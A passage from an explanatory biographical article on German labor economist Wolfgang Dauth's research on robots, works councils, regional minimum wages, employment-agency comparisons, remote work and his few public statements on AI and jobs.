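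Young people's education changed too. For each additional predicted robot per 1,000 workers, the share of workers aged 30 or under with a university degree rose by 0.11 percentage points, and the share with an apprenticeship fell by 0.09. The better-educated among them may have gained in the long run, despite having fewer factory jobs open to them.

Established workers were probably hard to dismiss, and their employers had new tasks for them. The estimated loss of factory jobs was smaller in regions with strong unions (0.26, compared with 0.75 elsewhere), but the standard errors are too large to establish a difference. Dauth and Findeisen returned to this question in a 2024 paper with Schlenker.

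The team followed 720,562 people who were between 22 and 44 years old and worked in manufacturing in 1994. Over twenty years, those at the 75th percentile of robot exposure in their industry spent 171 more days at their original workplace than those at the 25th. They spent about 59 percent of that additional time in a different occupation. Workers in the same industries had not stayed with their employers unusually long between 1978 and 1994, which makes robots a more likely cause of the longer stays.

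Total earnings hardly changed over twenty years. The estimated loss for the same comparison is 3,357 euros, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Machine operators, whose work robots replace most directly, lost about 41 percent of a year's pay.

The 2017 draft concluded that established workers accepted lower wages in return for job security. The 2021 article instead emphasizes that those who stayed at their plant gained. But they gained only 2.1 percent of a year's pay per robot, and they also worked there 8.4 days longer, or 2.3 percent of a year, which would be enough to account for the gain. The figures are therefore stronger evidence of longer employment than of robots raising pay.

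### The limits of predicted exposure

Dauth and colleagues calculate predicted robot exposure by assuming that an industry installs the same number of robots per worker everywhere. Two counties with equal shares of car workers get the same figure even if one has a highly automated plant and the other still does most of the work by hand. The measure therefore cannot show whether the factories that bought robots were the ones that cut jobs. Those factories may have grown while their less automated competitors shrank. Dauth and colleagues cite a Spanish study by Koch, Manuylov and Smolka in which firms created jobs after investing in robots.

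The figure of 275,000 lost factory jobs also depends on the same kind of assumption as the national totals in the trade study. The data end in 2014 and cover machines that mostly weld, lift and assemble. They are weak evidence about software that takes over office work, because such software could take over tasks in business services, the sector that absorbed the newcomers.

Newer work covers adjustments that these estimates leave out. The 2021 study of individuals excluded everyone over 44 in 1994, the group closest to retirement. In a 2025 discussion paper, *Training or Retiring?*, Dauth, Südekum, Bertermann and Wößmann examine further training and early retirement as responses to trade and technology, according to the IAB's list of his publications and projects.

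### Matching in Cities

The trade study also found that workers who changed plants within their industry early in a decade earned about 3 percent more than comparable colleagues already working at the new plant. The gap was wider in industries with strong export growth, which suggests that exports had led to better matches between workers and employers. Dauth, Findeisen and Südekum worked with Enrico Moretti, a Berkeley economist and partner in the DFG project, to study whether matching helped explain the large wage differences between German cities. They published a working paper in 2018 and the final article, *Matching in Cities*, in the *Journal of the European Economic Association* in 2022. Their main result, which they summarized in the title of an article for the IAB's online magazine that January, was that capable workers concentrate in high-paying workplaces and that this widens the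 wage gaps between regions.

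## Leading a department at the IAB and teaching in Bamberg, 2021 to 2026

Dauth has headed the IAB's "Regional Labour Markets" department since May 2021, according to the University of Bamberg's *Prof. Dr. Wolfgang Dauth*. He is also the university's Professor of Regional Labor Economics. Neither the university's profile of him nor the IAB's gives a starting date for the professorship or explains how he divides his time between the two posts.

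He co-edits the *Journal for Labour Market Research*, which published the guides to preparing register data that he wrote with colleagues in 2020 and 2023. He is also an associate editor of the *Journal of Regional Science* and a fellow of the research networks IZA, CESifo and RFBerlin. He sits on the committee for regional theory and policy of the Verein für Socialpolitik, the association of economists in the German-speaking countries.

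The University of Bamberg lists his current research topics as housing and the labor market, commuting, the matching of workers with employers, and how individual workers adjust to economic change. Trade is less prominent than it was in the 2010s. In 2024, for example, he published a discussion paper with Mense and Wrede on affordable housing and people's success in the labor market, and another with Braunschweig and Roth on job changes and matching.

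### Fair comparisons between employment agencies

The department also helps the Federal Employment Agency assess how well its local offices perform. The IAB sorts regions into groups with similar labor markets, so that each office can be compared with others in its group. A simple ranking by how many unemployed people find work would mostly reflect the local economy. An office in a region with high unemployment, such as Bremerhaven, could come last even if it did excellent work.

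To build such groups, analysts usually first estimate which local conditions, such as the mix of industries or the number of jobs within commuting distance, affect the result. They then use cluster analysis to group the most similar regions, giving more weight to the conditions that affect the result more.

Suppose two offices each find work for 30 percent of their unemployed clients within a year. If the average is 25 percent in the first office's group and 38 percent in the second's, the first is doing well relative to its group and the second is doing poorly.

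The result depends on which conditions the analysts include. If they leave out an important one, they blame offices for problems outside their control. But if they include something an office can influence, such as how long its clients have been unemployed, an office that does poor work may be grouped with weak offices and look average. Using more groups makes the offices in each group more alike but leaves each office with fewer others to learn from. Even a good classification measures only relative performance, so if every office in a group does badly, none of them stands out.

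Dauth has worked on these classifications since 2008. The short version of the first report, with Hirschenauer and Rüb, had a subtitle about not comparing apples with pears. Economic conditions change, so the groups need revising from time to time. The IAB lists these reports with Dauth as an author:

| What the classification is for | Year | Co-authors |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance and employment promotion | 2008 | Hirschenauer, Rüb |
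| | 2023 | Haas, Hirschenauer, Kaufmann, Moritz |
| Basic income support for jobseekers | 2013 | Dorner, Blien |
| | 2026 | Haas, Miele, Moritz |
| Vocational training | 2026 | Haas, Lerche, Moritz, Phan thi Hong, Wilkens |

The 2023 report is a new version of the classification published in 2008, while the two reports from 2026 cover other parts of the system. German law treats unemployment insurance and basic income support separately, in the third and second books of the Social Code. People on basic income support have often been out of work for a long time or never earned a claim to insurance benefits, so a region that is easy for offices serving one group may be hard for offices serving the other. Apprenticeships need their own classification because they depend on how many young people are looking for a place and how many places firms offer. The IAB is also running a project to test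 new methods for grouping regions.

### A minimum wage that varies by region

In October 2022 Germany raised its national minimum wage to 12 euros an hour. That year Dauth and Andreas Mense published a policy brief on the advantages and disadvantages of regional minimum wages. In a November interview with the IAB's online magazine, they pointed out that a uniform minimum ignores regional differences in purchasing power. The magazine presented a regional minimum wage as an idea to consider rather than a recommendation.

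One argument for regional minimum wages is based on purchasing power. If living costs are 20 percent higher in an expensive city, 12 euros there buy only what 10 euros buy elsewhere. A second argument is that the same minimum affects employers differently across regions. A minimum of 12 euros affects few jobs where a typical worker earns 24 euros an hour, because it is only half the usual wage. Where the typical worker earns 15 euros, it is 80 percent of the usual wage, and employers are more likely to cut jobs or hours.

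However, a lower minimum in poorer regions would hold down pay where it is already lowest and give workers another reason to leave. It might not protect many jobs, either. Employers who face little competition for staff can pay workers less than their output is worth, so a higher minimum can raise wages without making those workers unprofitable. Regional minimums would also need borders, and two bakeries a few kilometers apart could face different minimum wages even though they sell to the same customers and hire from the same towns.

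A national floor with a supplement in expensive cities would avoid cutting anyone's pay, but the problem of borders would remain, and employers in low-wage regions would get little help. The case for lower regional minimums therefore depends largely on whether the national minimum reduces employment in those regions.

### Works councils when robots arrive

*Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025), first released in 2024, combined workers' register data with information on which plants had adopted robots. This allowed a more direct test of whether organized labor protected jobs in those plants. The 2021 robot study had left that question open and could not show what happened inside the factories that bought robots.

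The study is about works councils, which employees elect to represent them at their plant. They are legally separate from unions, and many plants have none. Where one exists, German law requires the employer to consult it before every dismissal. The three economists asked whether workers who were already at a plant when it automated were less likely to leave if the plant had a works council.

Older workers, who have more trouble finding a new employer, benefited most from works councils in both employment and wages. The protective effect was weaker when labor was scarce, which Findeisen and colleagues attribute to the cost of replacing workers. An employer who would struggle to find new staff has good reason to keep the current ones, with or without a works council.

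Plants with works councils did not adopt fewer robots than plants without them. They bought higher-quality robots, trained more workers while introducing them, and had faster productivity growth afterwards. This is evidence against the worry that worker representation holds back new technology. One plausible explanation is that employers who find it harder to dismiss workers gain more from machines that make those workers more productive.

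It is harder to establish how much of this the works councils themselves cause, because plants with works councils differ from those without in other ways. For example, they tend to be larger, and large plants can more easily move people to other tasks. The weaker effect in tight labor markets fits the economists' explanation but does not prove it, because differences between plants would shrink whatever their cause when every employer wants to keep staff.

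The result may also help explain why robots affected Germany differently from the United States. Acemoglu et al. (2025) describe the job losses in the 2021 German study as smaller than those in the United States. Protection for existing staff is one possible reason, but it may not help the young people who, in that study, missed out on factory jobs. If works councils make dismissals harder, employers may cut hiring of newcomers even more.

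### Further training and early retirement

Older workers are also central to *Training or Retiring?* (2025), a paper by Bertermann, Dauth, Südekum and Ludger Wößmann, an economist at the University of Munich and the ifo Institute. The four studied what happens between a shock to an industry and the final change in jobs and wages. Workers can learn new skills, which raises productivity, or retire early, which moves part of the cost to the public pension system.

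They gathered new data on both responses for Germany's local labor markets and compared them with the usual measures of how exposed each area was to robots and foreign competition. The study covers 1994 to 2014, the same years as the 2021 robot study.

| Shock | Further training | Early retirement of manufacturing workers |
|---|---|---|
| Import competition | Fell, especially in manufacturing | Rose |
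| Robots | Rose, especially in services affected indirectly | Rose |

Import competition thus reduced training in the sector where workers were most likely to need new skills. A firm that expects to shrink has little reason to train its staff and may not have the money. This is worse for the workers, who may need those skills in other jobs. The increase in training that came with robots was mostly outside the factories, which fits the earlier finding of job growth in services.

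The 2021 robot study found small income losses, but it left out older workers, and the rise in early retirement suggests that some of the adjustment took place among them. Early retirement may also partly explain why import competition did not raise registered unemployment in the 2014 trade study.

Bertermann and colleagues conclude that governments could encourage the responses that raise productivity. But because the study compares regions, it cannot show whether the people who retired early had worked at the plants that installed robots. A policy aimed at particular employers would need plant-level evidence, like that in the works council study.

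### Living farther from work

In 2026 the *Journal of Urban Economics* published *Working from home increases work–home distances*, by Coskun Dalgic, Dauth, Gartner, Stops and Weber. They had released it as a discussion paper in 2024 and summarized it for the newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* in June 2025. Their main finding is that working from home leads people to live farther from their workplaces.

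Dauth and Haller had already reported a clear trend toward longer commutes in 2018, before the pandemic. That people lived farther from work in 2022 than in 2019 is therefore not enough to show that working from home was the cause. Researchers need to separate its effect from the older trend, for instance by comparing occupations that people can do at home with ones they cannot.

This is likely because people who commute less often can accept a longer journey in return for a better job or a cheaper home. They may still travel less overall. Someone who lives 20 kilometers from work and commutes five days a week travels 200 kilometers, while someone who lives 40 kilometers away and commutes twice a week travels 160.

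The finding also matters for the county comparisons in Dauth's other studies. If office workers increasingly live several counties away from their employers, a shock to a city's firms will affect households over a much wider area. Comparing counties could then understate the shock's effects, especially in occupations that people can do from home.

### Public statements on artificial intelligence

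Dauth has said little in public about AI and jobs. Science Media Center Germany, which supplies journalists with comments from scientists, lists one statement by him in its profile *Prof. Dr. Wolfgang Dauth*. The statement is about the effects AI could be expected to have on the labor market, and is dated 12 May 2023, less than six months after the release of ChatGPT. The profile gives only the statement's title and date, not what he said.

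For a hearing in February 2019, before generative AI was in wide use, he had worked with Matthes, Dengler, Gartner and Zika on written answers for a commission of the German parliament on vocational training in the digital world of work. In May 2024 he and Moritz published an account of a panel discussion on how regions were coping with digital and ecological change. The IAB lists him as a member of its working group on that subject, and he has a current project there on how automation and decarbonization affect individual careers. None of this work is a forecast about AI, and he does not appear to have published one between 2024 and 2026.

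The IAB has published a great deal on AI, including a submission on AI and the labor market for a hearing on 8 September 2026 of the German Council of Economic Experts, which advises the government. The institute put the submission online on 19 November, according to its page *Zur Entwicklung des deutschen Arbeitsmarkts, der Arbeitskräfteallokation und den Auswirkungen der KI* (Steele, 2026). The IAB's *All publications on the topic "Arbeitsmarkt und künstliche Intelligenz"* lists 26 authors for it, including Schlenker, Gartner, Stops and Weber, who worked with Dauth on the studies of works councils and working from home. Dauth is not among the 26, so the submission's positions should not be attributed to him.

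In their work on AI, some of his colleagues have taken up a question from the robot studies, whether new technology mainly affects people just starting out. In October 2026 Arntz, Dinelli and Schlenker published an article on whether AI was destroying jobs for newcomers and concluded, with reservations, that it was not.
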